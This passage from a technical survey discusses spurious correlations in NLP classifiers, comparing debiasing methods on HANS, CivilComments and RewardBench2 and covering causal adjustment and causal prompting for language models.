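Erasure changes the representation instead. *LEACE* (2023) provides a formula for the linear erasure described earlier for hospital sources. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that for a binary cue, this removes at most one direction. As with the hospitals, that direction can also carry part of the task signal, here because negated pairs are mostly contradictions. The paper also contrasts erasure over the whole dataset with a constraint applied separately within each stratum of the task. Here, that would mean comparing negated contradictions only with other contradictions,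 so that the label doesn't contribute to the difference.

### Why the best method depends on the task

Ravuru and Srivastava compared these methods on MultiNLI and CivilComments. The table gives accuracy on HANS and worst-group accuracy on CivilComments, in percent, averaged over three runs. Each CivilComments group pairs one of the two labels with one of eight identities, such as Christian, black or female.

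| Method | HANS, BERT | HANS, RoBERTa | CivilComments, BERT | CivilComments, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 52.4 | 74.5 | 59.0 | 55.7 |
| Product of experts | 63.8 | 78.0 | 66.0 | 64.9 |
| Product of experts with inverse-probability weights | 65.0 | 78.6 | 64.7 | 61.8 |
| Last layer retrained on balanced groups | – | – | 71.8 | 72.1 |
| Whole model retrained on balanced groups | 56.8 | 76.7 | 67.0 | 71.8 |
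| Errors upweighted | 58.2 | 72.5 | – | – |
| Directions erased | 57.3 | 71.6 | 65.4 | 64.6 |

Combining product of experts with inverse-probability weights raised BERT's accuracy on HANS by 12.58 points and lowered accuracy on MultiNLI by at most 1.2 points. Most of the hard cases remain unsolved, with accuracy rising from 1% to 19% on subsequence non-entailments and from 5% to 35% on constituent ones. Erasure lowered BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI by about 15 points. Retraining only the last layer did not make BERT more robust and lowered its accuracy on MultiNLI by 3.4 points, but the same method did best on CivilComments, raising worst-group accuracy from 58.97% to 71.84%.

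Ravuru and Srivastava attribute the reversal to the kind of shortcut. In MultiNLI, the cues are patterns across two sentences and are associated with three different labels, so a new final layer on top of a fixed encoder is too simple to correct for them. In CivilComments, the cues are identity words all associated with the "toxic" label, and the encoder already separates toxic from other comments well. Results on HANS partly support this explanation, since retraining the whole model on the balanced groups helped there, by 4.4 points for BERT.

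Class balance may be just as important. MultiNLI's labels are equally common, but only 11% of the CivilComments training data are toxic. Comments that mention an identity are toxic about twice as often as the rest (16% against 8%), but most are still non-toxic. Under standard training, the model does worst on toxic comments that mention Christians, so its main failing there is that it predicts "toxic" too rarely. Balancing the groups makes half of the retraining data toxic, which would correct this whether or not the model still relied on the identity cue.

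In one comparison in *UNMASK*, the researchers chose cues by the mutual information of single words and got only insults, with no identity words. Retraining the last layer on groups balanced for those insults still raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 64.8%, though results varied widely between runs. Adding *UNMASK*'s statistical tests to the word list raised it to 68.2%. A control that balanced the labels and ignored every cue would show how much of the full gain to 71.8% is related to identity.

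A drop in measured reliance on a cue isn't enough to choose a method, because a classifier that becomes less confident about everything will also react less to an edit. On MultiNLI, retraining BERT's last layer shrank the effect of removing the cues by 62%, compared with 52% for product of experts. But retraining lowered worst-group accuracy, with groups defined by label and negation, from 62% to 38%, while product of experts raised it to 71%.

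The table has no CivilComments score for upweighting errors because BERT misclassified only about 3% of the training examples, too few for the method to work. Whether it works depends on the set-up, as *Let Samples Speak* (2025) lists a worst-group accuracy of 69.3% for upweighting, against 57.1% for standard training.

### False alarms and missed abuse

The last-layer result is close to the 70.1% that earlier work achieved with hand-labelled groups. *UNMASK*'s programs found six of the eight identities without labels, missing only "male" and "female". Other methods that need no group labels in training reach similar or higher scores. Zhou and Zhu raised worst-group accuracy from 57.4% to 70.7% on CivilComments and from 67.9% to 75.2% on MultiNLI. *Let Samples Speak* identifies common and rare groups by how examples cluster in the model's internal representation, then trains a new classifier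 on a balanced sample. Its worst-group accuracy on CivilComments was 79.5%, but average accuracy fell from 92.3% to 87.2%. Since nearly nine in ten comments are harmless, most of the additional errors are probably harmless comments that the classifier now labels toxic.

A single worst-group score doesn't show this trade-off between accuracy on toxic and non-toxic comments. Under product of experts, worst-group accuracy was 66.0% with *UNMASK*'s cues and 69.3% with the list of insults. Compared with the average of three simpler ways of choosing cues, *UNMASK* was more accurate on non-toxic comments for all eight identities, by up to 6.1 points, and less accurate on toxic comments for all eight, by up to 5.9 points. Averaged over all 16 groups, the methods differed by less than 0.6 points.

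Suppressing the link between identity and toxicity thus reduced false alarms about people who mention their religion or race, but it also caused more abuse aimed at them to be missed. The insult list scores better on worst-group accuracy only because the weakest group is a toxic one. A forum that automatically deletes flagged comments might reasonably prefer the classifier with fewer false alarms.

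### Length and format in preference data

The discovery steps also work when there is no classifier to test. Ravuru and Srivastava applied them to RewardBench2, a benchmark for reward models, which score a language model's responses by how much people would like them. Each item has a prompt with preferred and rejected responses.

| Part of the benchmark | Cue | Goes with | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
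| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.4 |
| Focus | More than three bullet points | Rejected | 6.1 |
| Safety | Request for personal information, met with a refusal | Preferred | 161 |
| Safety | Apologetic words | Preferred | 25.5 |
| Math | "Let me help you solve this step by step" | Preferred | 22.7 |
| Factuality | Section headings | Preferred | 2.8 |
| Ties | Response much longer than the prompt | Rejected | 2.0 |

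In the Focus part, 82% of responses with more than 300 words are rejected, compared with about 42% of shorter responses. A reward model that gave long answers lower scores would therefore do well there without judging whether an answer stayed on topic. The length cue also appears in Ties, which was meant to be neutral with respect to length. In the part that tests precise instruction-following, none of 95 candidate cues passed.

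Some of these correlations are probably accidents. In Ties, responses that name a Harry Potter house tend to be preferred because of the topics of a few questions. The strongest cue may not be spurious, because refusing to reveal someone's personal information is usually the right response. Nobody has yet edited these cues out of the responses to see which reward models depend on them, so the odds ratios describe the benchmark and not any model's behaviour.

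## How the cases compare, and when adjustment is justified

The first three cases in the table are mainly diagnoses of a shortcut. For SNLI and HANS, the table lists one of several repairs researchers have tried. In the other five cases, the aim was to remove the correlation.

| Case | What produced the correlation | Cause on record? | What the researchers changed | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
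| SNLI | Workers' habits in writing a hypothesis for each label | No | Added pairs with edited premises, so that give-away phrases occur with other labels | Original and edited pair both right: 63.5% → 81.0% | SNLI: 89.4% → 88.4% |
| HANS | Workers' reuse of the premise's words in entailments | No | Added 1,215 pairs with subject and object swapped | HANS: 57% → 62% | Entailments with full overlap: 96% → 77% |
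| Sentence templates | One template for each subject area | Yes, by design | Nothing | – | – |
| Twitter users' city | Sampling that tied gender to city | Yes | Added gender features, then averaged over gender | About 20 points under large shifts | About 2 points without a shift |
| Hospital notes | Different rates of drug abuse in the notes from each source | Yes | Added source features, then averaged over sources | 0.02 to 0.06 AUPRC when the shift reverses the training association | 0.01 to 0.02 when it strengthens it |
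| Hidden annotator preferences | Presumed preferences of SNLI and FEVER annotators | No | Learned three vectors and subtracted the hypothesis-only prediction | Higher scores than earlier methods on the harder tests | Little on the ordinary tests |
| Learned environments | Word overlap and other cues in MultiNLI | No | Pushed classifiers for different parts of the data to agree | HANS: 62.4% → 72.7% | MultiNLI: 84.5% → 82.3% |
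| *UNMASK* | Overlap, negation and length cues in MultiNLI | No, but programs detect the cues | Combined product of experts with example weights | HANS: 52.4% → 65.0% | MultiNLI: up to 1.2 points |

Only the studies of Twitter users and hospital notes apply backdoor adjustment to a recorded confounder. The table cannot show which method works best, because the baselines differ. Standard BERT scores 62.4% on HANS in the study of learned environments and 52.4% in *UNMASK*. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* reports 99.2% on entailments and 12.9% on non-entailments for the same model, an average of about 56%. Learned environments have a higher final score than *UNMASK*'s method, 72.7% compared with 65.0%, but a smaller improvement over the baseline, 10.3 points compared with 12.6. The gap between the baselines is about as large as these improvements, so a fair ranking would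 require running both methods with the same training set-up.

The gain from adjustment also depends on the shift the researchers chose to test. The Twitter experiment reversed a strong correlation between gender and city, whereas source and label were only weakly associated in the hospital notes. Both used the same method, so this difference probably explains the much larger gain on Twitter.

The benefit of adjustment also depends on how the text is represented. In *Enhancing Robustness of Foundation Model Representations under Provenance-related Distribution Shifts*, Ding and colleagues measured how steeply performance on hospital notes changed as the test mix moved away from the training mix. When 20% of all passages were positive, adjustment reduced this slope from 0.035 to 0.005 for Sentence-BERT embeddings. Llama 2 7B embeddings had a slope of only 0.012 without adjustment, and adjusting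 them made relatively little difference. Adjustment can therefore look weak because the original classifier had little bias to remove.

### Is every single-word correlation spurious?

Removing a correlation is an improvement only if the model should not have used it. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) takes the strictest position, arguing that no single feature in a language understanding task should carry any information about the label.

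A competent speaker knows that "amazing" can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence, and would not judge a review by that word alone. Most reviews with "amazing" are positive because of how people usually use the word, and a model that exploits this correlation may score well without understanding how words combine. Gardner and colleagues call a task a competency problem if every label is equally likely given any single feature.

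They model biased data collection as a process of rejection. Suppose a person draws examples from an unbiased source and, whenever a certain word occurs with a negative label, discards the example with probability r. Among the remaining examples,

P(positive | word) = 1 / (2 − r)

With r = 0.5, this probability is 0.67 instead of 0.5. Collecting more data in the same way only makes the deviation easier to detect, so larger datasets should have more detectable artifacts.

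To detect them, Gardner and colleagues use a standard test for proportions:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences with a given label, and p₀ is the share expected by chance, which is one third for SNLI. The test covers 28,000 words and corrects for the number of tests, so a word needs a z of about 5 to count as an artifact. A word that occurs 100 times reaches this threshold if 57% of its occurrences have the same label, while a word that occurs 10,000 times needs only 36%.

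The test ranks cues differently from PMI. For contradiction in SNLI, PMI puts "in the" far below both "nobody is" and "nobody has", but the test puts it between them, with z values of about 60 for "nobody is", 33 for "in the" and 26 for "nobody has". The words with the highest z for neutral hypotheses are "for" and "to", which are very common but only slightly associated with the label.

Such words also affect models' predictions. Gardner and colleagues tested an ALBERT model trained on SNLI with one-word inputs, comparing the 50 words with the highest z for each label with the 50 lowest. The model gave the label a higher probability for the high-z words than for the low-z words, by 14.7 points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. They caution that one-word inputs are unnatural and that the model may treat the same words differently in a sentence.

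Their analysis also applies to repairs that edit existing examples. If every edit reverses the label, a word that the edit leaves in place predicts the opposite label just as strongly. Gardner and colleagues therefore advise changing the label in about half of the edits. In BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, edits changed the answer a little under half the time for a typical word, and the edited questions had almost no detectable artifacts. In a set of film reviews, every edit reversed the sentiment, and the edited reviews had about as many artifacts as the originals. Training on originals and edits together should still help, because each word left in place then occurs with both labels.

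### Correlation without relevance, and relevance without correlation

Eisenstein answers this argument with a toy grammar, which shows that a word can correlate with the sentiment without helping to determine it, and can help to determine it without correlating with it. Each sentence in the grammar has a subject (pizza or sushi), a verb such as "was" or "wasn't", and an adjective. Only the verb and the adjective determine the sentiment.

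A number α sets how strongly the subject correlates with the sentiment. Positive sentences about pizza and negative sentences about sushi each have probability (1 + α)/4, and the two opposite pairings each have probability (1 − α)/4. With α = 0.6, 80% of the pizza sentences are positive, compared with 20% of the sushi sentences. The subject is correlated with the sentiment but causally irrelevant to it, because replacing "pizza" with "sushi" never changes the sentiment of a sentence.

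Two more numbers control negation. A share β₊ of positive sentences are plain, like "was delicious", and the rest are negated, like "wasn't disappointing". A share β₋ of negative sentences are plain, like "was disappointing", and the rest are negated, like "wasn't delicious". If both shares are one half, neither "wasn't" nor "delicious" alone is correlated with the sentiment, even though both are causally relevant, since changing either one reverses it.

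People usually prefer plain statements. If both shares are 0.9, 90% of the sentences with "delicious" are positive, which is a spurious correlation under Gardner and colleagues' definition. Eisenstein would instead target words like "pizza".

The better criterion depends on the purpose. A test set in which "delicious" does not predict the label is a good way to test whether a model can combine adjectives with negation. But a classifier for real reviews may lose accuracy if it cannot use "delicious" as evidence in sentences it does not fully understand. Gardner and colleagues accept that word-level cues are useful when the only goal is to classify reviews accurately.

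Neither criterion distinguishes "wasn't" from "delicious", because both affect the sentiment. Researchers nevertheless worry much more about models that rely on negation.

### Features that a model needs but should not rely on alone

In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He explain this worry with two quantities from causal inference. The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing the feature would change an example's label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label would change its label to the one in question.

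The director's name in "Spielberg's new film is brilliant" is neither necessary nor sufficient for positive sentiment. By contrast, the "not" in "The differential will not grow" is necessary for the sentence to contradict a premise about the differential compounding over time, but it isn't sufficient, because adding "not" to other hypotheses often doesn't produce a contradiction. Word overlap is also necessary in many entailments. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor", but changing "actor" to "teacher" in the hypothesis makes the pair neutral.

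If this distinction is right, a model trained on balanced data should be unaffected by an irrelevant feature but still affected by a necessary one. Joshi, Pan and He tested this with RoBERTa-large on MultiNLI. They trained on one group of pairs and tested on another, with balanced labels in both. When the groups differed in whether the hypothesis ended in "!!", performance was similar on both. But models trained on pairs with high word overlap did poorly on pairs with low overlap, especially entailments.

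The comparison is somewhat uneven. The researchers added the exclamation marks themselves, so the two groups were otherwise alike, but low-overlap entailments often require different knowledge, such as that northern Canada is cold. A naturally occurring irrelevant feature would have been a better control.

The distinction also implies that deleting a necessary feature from the internal representation will hurt the model's performance, because the model needs that feature in combination with others. When Joshi, Pan and He removed the directions that encode word overlap, accuracy fell sharply on non-entailments with high overlap, but removing the directions for "!!" had little effect. *UNMASK*'s results are consistent with this, since erasing overlap and negation cues lowered BERT's score on MultiNLI by about 15 points.

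A debiased model may therefore still represent a necessary feature, so finding overlap inside one does not prove that debiasing failed. One measure of how easily a feature can be read from a model was 3.5 for overlap after standard training and between 3.6 and 4.2 after three debiasing methods. For "!!", balancing the data reduced it from 47.6 to 10.2, but the other two methods left it at 42.9 and 48.5. The two kinds of feature therefore differ clearly only after balancing.

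The model has to learn how a necessary feature combines with the rest of the text, and reweighting cannot add combinations that are missing from the data.

### Measuring the effect of one word

In IMDB film reviews, "and" correlates more strongly with positive sentiment than "excellent" does, so correlation is a poor guide to which words affect the label. Researchers could try to identify those words automatically by comparing similar sentences with and without each word. This comparison estimates the word's average causal effect on the label, which should be near zero for "and".

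In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations via Counterfactual Contrastive Learning*, Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) find that a sentiment word's effect shrinks when other words express the same sentiment. In Kindle book reviews, positive words had an average effect of 0.547 when the rest of the sentence contained equal numbers of positive and negative words, but only 0.239 when it contained three more positive words than negative ones. For instance, "This movie is excellent and marvelous" stays positive without "excellent", so a method that discards words with small effects could discard "excellent".

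Cheng and colleagues rank words by a combination of necessity and sufficiency instead. To estimate these, they assume that a word never pushes the label in opposite directions in different sentences. Let p₁ be the probability of a positive label with the word and p₀ the probability without it. For a positive word, their formulas simplify to

necessity = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

sufficiency = (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀)

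Necessity and sufficiency both rescale the word's effect, p₁ − p₀. Suppose "marvelous" already makes a sentence positive with probability 0.90, and adding "excellent" raises this to 0.98. The effect and the necessity are both about 0.08, but the sufficiency is 0.80. Of the three, only sufficiency avoids the problem that Cheng and colleagues identified.

They trained classifiers on one set of reviews, such as food reviews, and tested them on another, such as film reviews. In six such tests with BERT, their method beat standard training by 1.4 to 3.1 points, but it beat the best method based on average effects by less than one point each time. With RoBERTa, it had the highest score in three of the six tests.

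An earlier version, *Revealing the Limitations of Exploiting Causal Effects to Resolve Linguistic Spurious Correlations* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025), compared the chosen words with human judgements. On IMDB, at most 46% of the words the method removed had been marked as spurious by people. Choosing at random among the words people had marked as causal or spurious would give 34%.

They also concede that words such as "not", "never" and "hardly" may violate their assumption. "Not" makes "delicious" negative and "disappointing" positive, so its average effect can be zero even though removing it reverses the sentiment each time. The method is therefore least reliable for the kind of feature that Joshi, Pan and He consider most common in language tasks. Cheng, Zhou and colleagues note in *Text Embedding as Treatment* that treating a word as either present or absent also works poorly for rare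 words and does not extend to new ones.

### A recorded cause that comes before the text

Backdoor adjustment requires data on every variable that influences both the text and the label. Adjusting for a Twitter user's gender, for example, does not remove confounding by age, and researchers cannot detect a missing confounder from the texts and labels alone.

In *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification*, Ding and colleagues compare their problem with a standard medical one. Age affects both chronic kidney disease and mortality, so it confounds a study of whether the disease raises mortality. Their graph for hospital notes has the same shape, but they call it "non-causal". Like Landeiro and Culotta, they want stable predictions rather than an estimate of a causal effect.

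The variable also must not be a collider or a consequence of the text. For instance, the number of angry replies to a comment may help predict whether the comment is toxic, but the replies are a consequence of the comment.

Cues computed from the text cannot serve as confounders either. For the hypothesis "Nobody is in a pool", the backdoor formula would require the probability of contradiction if this same sentence contained no negation, which is impossible. Balancing the data avoids this problem because it requires only examples of each label with and without negation. *UNMASK* can therefore reweight examples by cues that are unsuitable for backdoor adjustment.

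### Overlap between the strata

Adjustment also needs positivity, or overlap: every stratum must contain every kind of text. *Text and Causal Inference* (2020) gives the usual definition for a treatment T and adjustment variables Z:

0 < P(T = 1 | Z = z) < 1 for every z

In text classification, the text takes the place of the treatment, and long texts easily fail the condition. Suppose two sources are equally common and a text contains ten words, each twice as common in source A as in B. If the words occur independently within each source, the odds that the text came from A are 2¹⁰ to 1, or about 1,000 to 1. The data from B then contain almost no evidence about such texts.

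In *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, Gui and Veitch (2022) show what goes wrong when researchers adjust for too much text. They ask whether a polite email gets a faster reply than a rude one. The topic may affect both politeness and reply time, and adjusting for the whole email would account for it. However, the whole email also reveals whether it is polite, so researchers can't compare polite and rude emails with exactly the same words.

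Gui and Veitch train a model to make two predictions from each email, the reply time if it were polite and the reply time if it were rude. They then adjust for these two predictions instead of the text. The predictions keep the information about reply time and drop whatever only reveals politeness. The method still requires polite and rude emails with similar pairs of predictions.

Zhang and Cai (2025), in *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation*, study a case in which the text describes the confounders and the treatment is medical. They want to estimate how intravenous fluids affect intensive care patients at risk of sepsis. Clinical notes record relevant details missing from the structured data, such as a patient's confusion or an uncertain diagnosis.

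In a simulation, Zhang and Cai let one hidden variable determine the chance of treatment, with good overlap between treated and untreated patients. When they estimated this chance from many text-like features instead, the estimates moved towards 0 and 1, with many below 0.03 or above 0.97, and adding features made this worse. A treated patient with an estimated chance of 0.03 gets a weight of 33, so a few patients can dominate the result. Their remedy is to select a small set of words that still captures the confounding.

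In text classification, overlap tends to be weakest when adjustment matters most. A confounder can cause a large bias only if it can be predicted well from the text, but when a text identifies its source perfectly, the other sources contain no comparable texts. Landeiro and Culotta's classifier uses a single weight for each word, so it extrapolates where overlap is missing. This works only if each word relates to the label in the same way in every group.

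Training a second classifier to predict the confounder from the text is a useful check. Near-perfect accuracy would suggest that the adjusted predictions depend on the model's assumptions. Reweighting has a weaker requirement, that every combination of label and confounder occurs in the data, but the Canadian speeches did not meet it at first.

### The kind of shift

Adjustment also assumes that part of what the model learned will stay true. The log-odds argument for Landeiro and Culotta's classifier requires new texts to be worded like the training texts with the same label and source. This could hold if a hospital starts to treat fewer drug users. It would fail if new software inserted "denies drug use" into every note by default, and knowing which hospital each note came from would not help.

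What stays fixed across environments depends on whether the label, a confounder or selection produced the shortcut. Even when stable features exist, invariant risk minimisation may not find them. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski show in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* that, in the linear case, the method fails to recover the best invariant predictor more often than it succeeds.

Even when the assumptions hold, adjustment is justified only if the shift it helps with is likely enough to make up for the loss in performance otherwise. In the earlier two-source example with "excellent", adjustment lowers accuracy by 4 points if the label rates stay the same and raises it by 44 if they swap, so it improves expected accuracy if the chance of a swap is above one in twelve. If adjustment on hospital notes lowers performance by 0.02 under one shift and raises it by 0.04 under the other,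 it is justified only if the probability of the second shift is above one third.

### Pretraining data and front-door adjustment

A language model can also learn spurious correlations during pretraining. Lu, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Procedural Planning with Commonsense Prompting*, describe a model that wrote "find television" in a household plan where the right step was "find book". They attribute the error to an association between televisions and living rooms. They treat the model's pretrained knowledge as an unobservable confounder because they do not know what was in the pretraining data. Yang, Huang and Wei (2023), in *Concept-wise Fine-tuning Matters in Preventing Negative Transfer*, reject backdoor adjustment for image models because it would require access to the pretraining dataset.

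OLMo's training data are public, but stratifying them for backdoor adjustment would still require a record of every variable that might matter. The trained weights also combine what the model learned from all the strata, so adjusting would generally mean retraining the model.

Front-door adjustment is Pearl's method for estimating an effect when the confounder is unobserved. It uses a mediator, a variable through which the cause affects the outcome. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Unbiased Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks in Large Language Models*, state its three conditions, here for a query Q, an answer A and a written chain of reasoning C as the mediator:

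- every directed path from Q to A passes through C;
- no unblocked backdoor path connects Q and C;
- Q blocks every backdoor path from C to A.

The effect is then

P(A|do(Q)) = Σ_c P(c|Q) Σ_q P(A|c, q) P(q)

The outer sum weights each chain of reasoning by how often the query leads to it. The inner sum estimates each chain's effect on the answer by backdoor adjustment, with the query as the confounder.

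For example, suppose two queries are equally common, and the first leads to a sound chain 80% of the time. A sound chain gives a certain answer with probability 0.9 after the first query and 0.7 after the second. For an unsound chain, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.3. The ordinary probability of the answer after the first query is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. Front-door adjustment first averages the answer's probability over the two queries, which gives 0.8 for sound chains and 0.4 for unsound ones. It then weights these averages by how often the first query leads to each kind of chain, which gives 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72.

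The example works only if both kinds of chain occur after both queries, which is another overlap requirement. Real reasoning is usually too specific to meet this requirement. For example, a chain about an actress's middle name does not follow an arithmetic question, so the inner average has no data for most combinations of query and chain.

*Causal Prompting* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) approximates the formula by sampling many chains of reasoning and grouping similar ones. It uses the size of each group to estimate P(c|Q). For each group, it finds worked examples that might improve the reasoning, prompts the model again, and takes a weighted vote over the answers. It varies only the examples, because changing the test question would change its meaning.

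Their method also depends on doubtful causal assumptions. They assume that the hidden bias does not affect the reasoning, arguing that models often start well and go wrong at the last step. But the same network generates both the reasoning and the answer, so there is little reason to think the bias affects only the answer. They also cite evidence that a model's answer does not always follow from its written reasoning. When it doesn't, the query affects the answer without going through that reasoning, which violates the first condition.

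Zhao and colleagues address a different violation. External documents can influence both the query and the reasoning, so they condition on these documents, E. In one of their examples, a majority vote over five chains gives the wrong middle name for an actress, and their method selects the right one. Because the query is fixed, however, they drop the average over queries:

P(A|do(Q)) = Σ_c,e P(c|Q, e) P(A|c, Q, e) P(e)

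Summing over the chains now gives Σ_e P(A|Q, e) P(e), which is ordinary backdoor adjustment for the documents. The calculation no longer includes the hidden bias that motivated the method. *Debiasing Large Language Models via Adaptive Causal Prompting with Sketch-of-Thought* (2026) also conditions on external knowledge and uses a sketch of the reasoning as the mediator.

It seems possible to manipulate a language model's query like a treatment, although *Causal Prompting for Implicit Sentiment Analysis with Large Language Models* (2025) argues that nobody can and that the standard formula therefore does not apply to language models. A tester can give a model any prompt and record its answers, and the pretraining data do not influence which prompt the tester chooses. No backdoor path then leads into the prompt, so P(A|do(Q)) is the distribution of the model's answers. Any bias from pretraining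 is part of the prompt's effect on the answer, so a correct estimate of that effect would include it.
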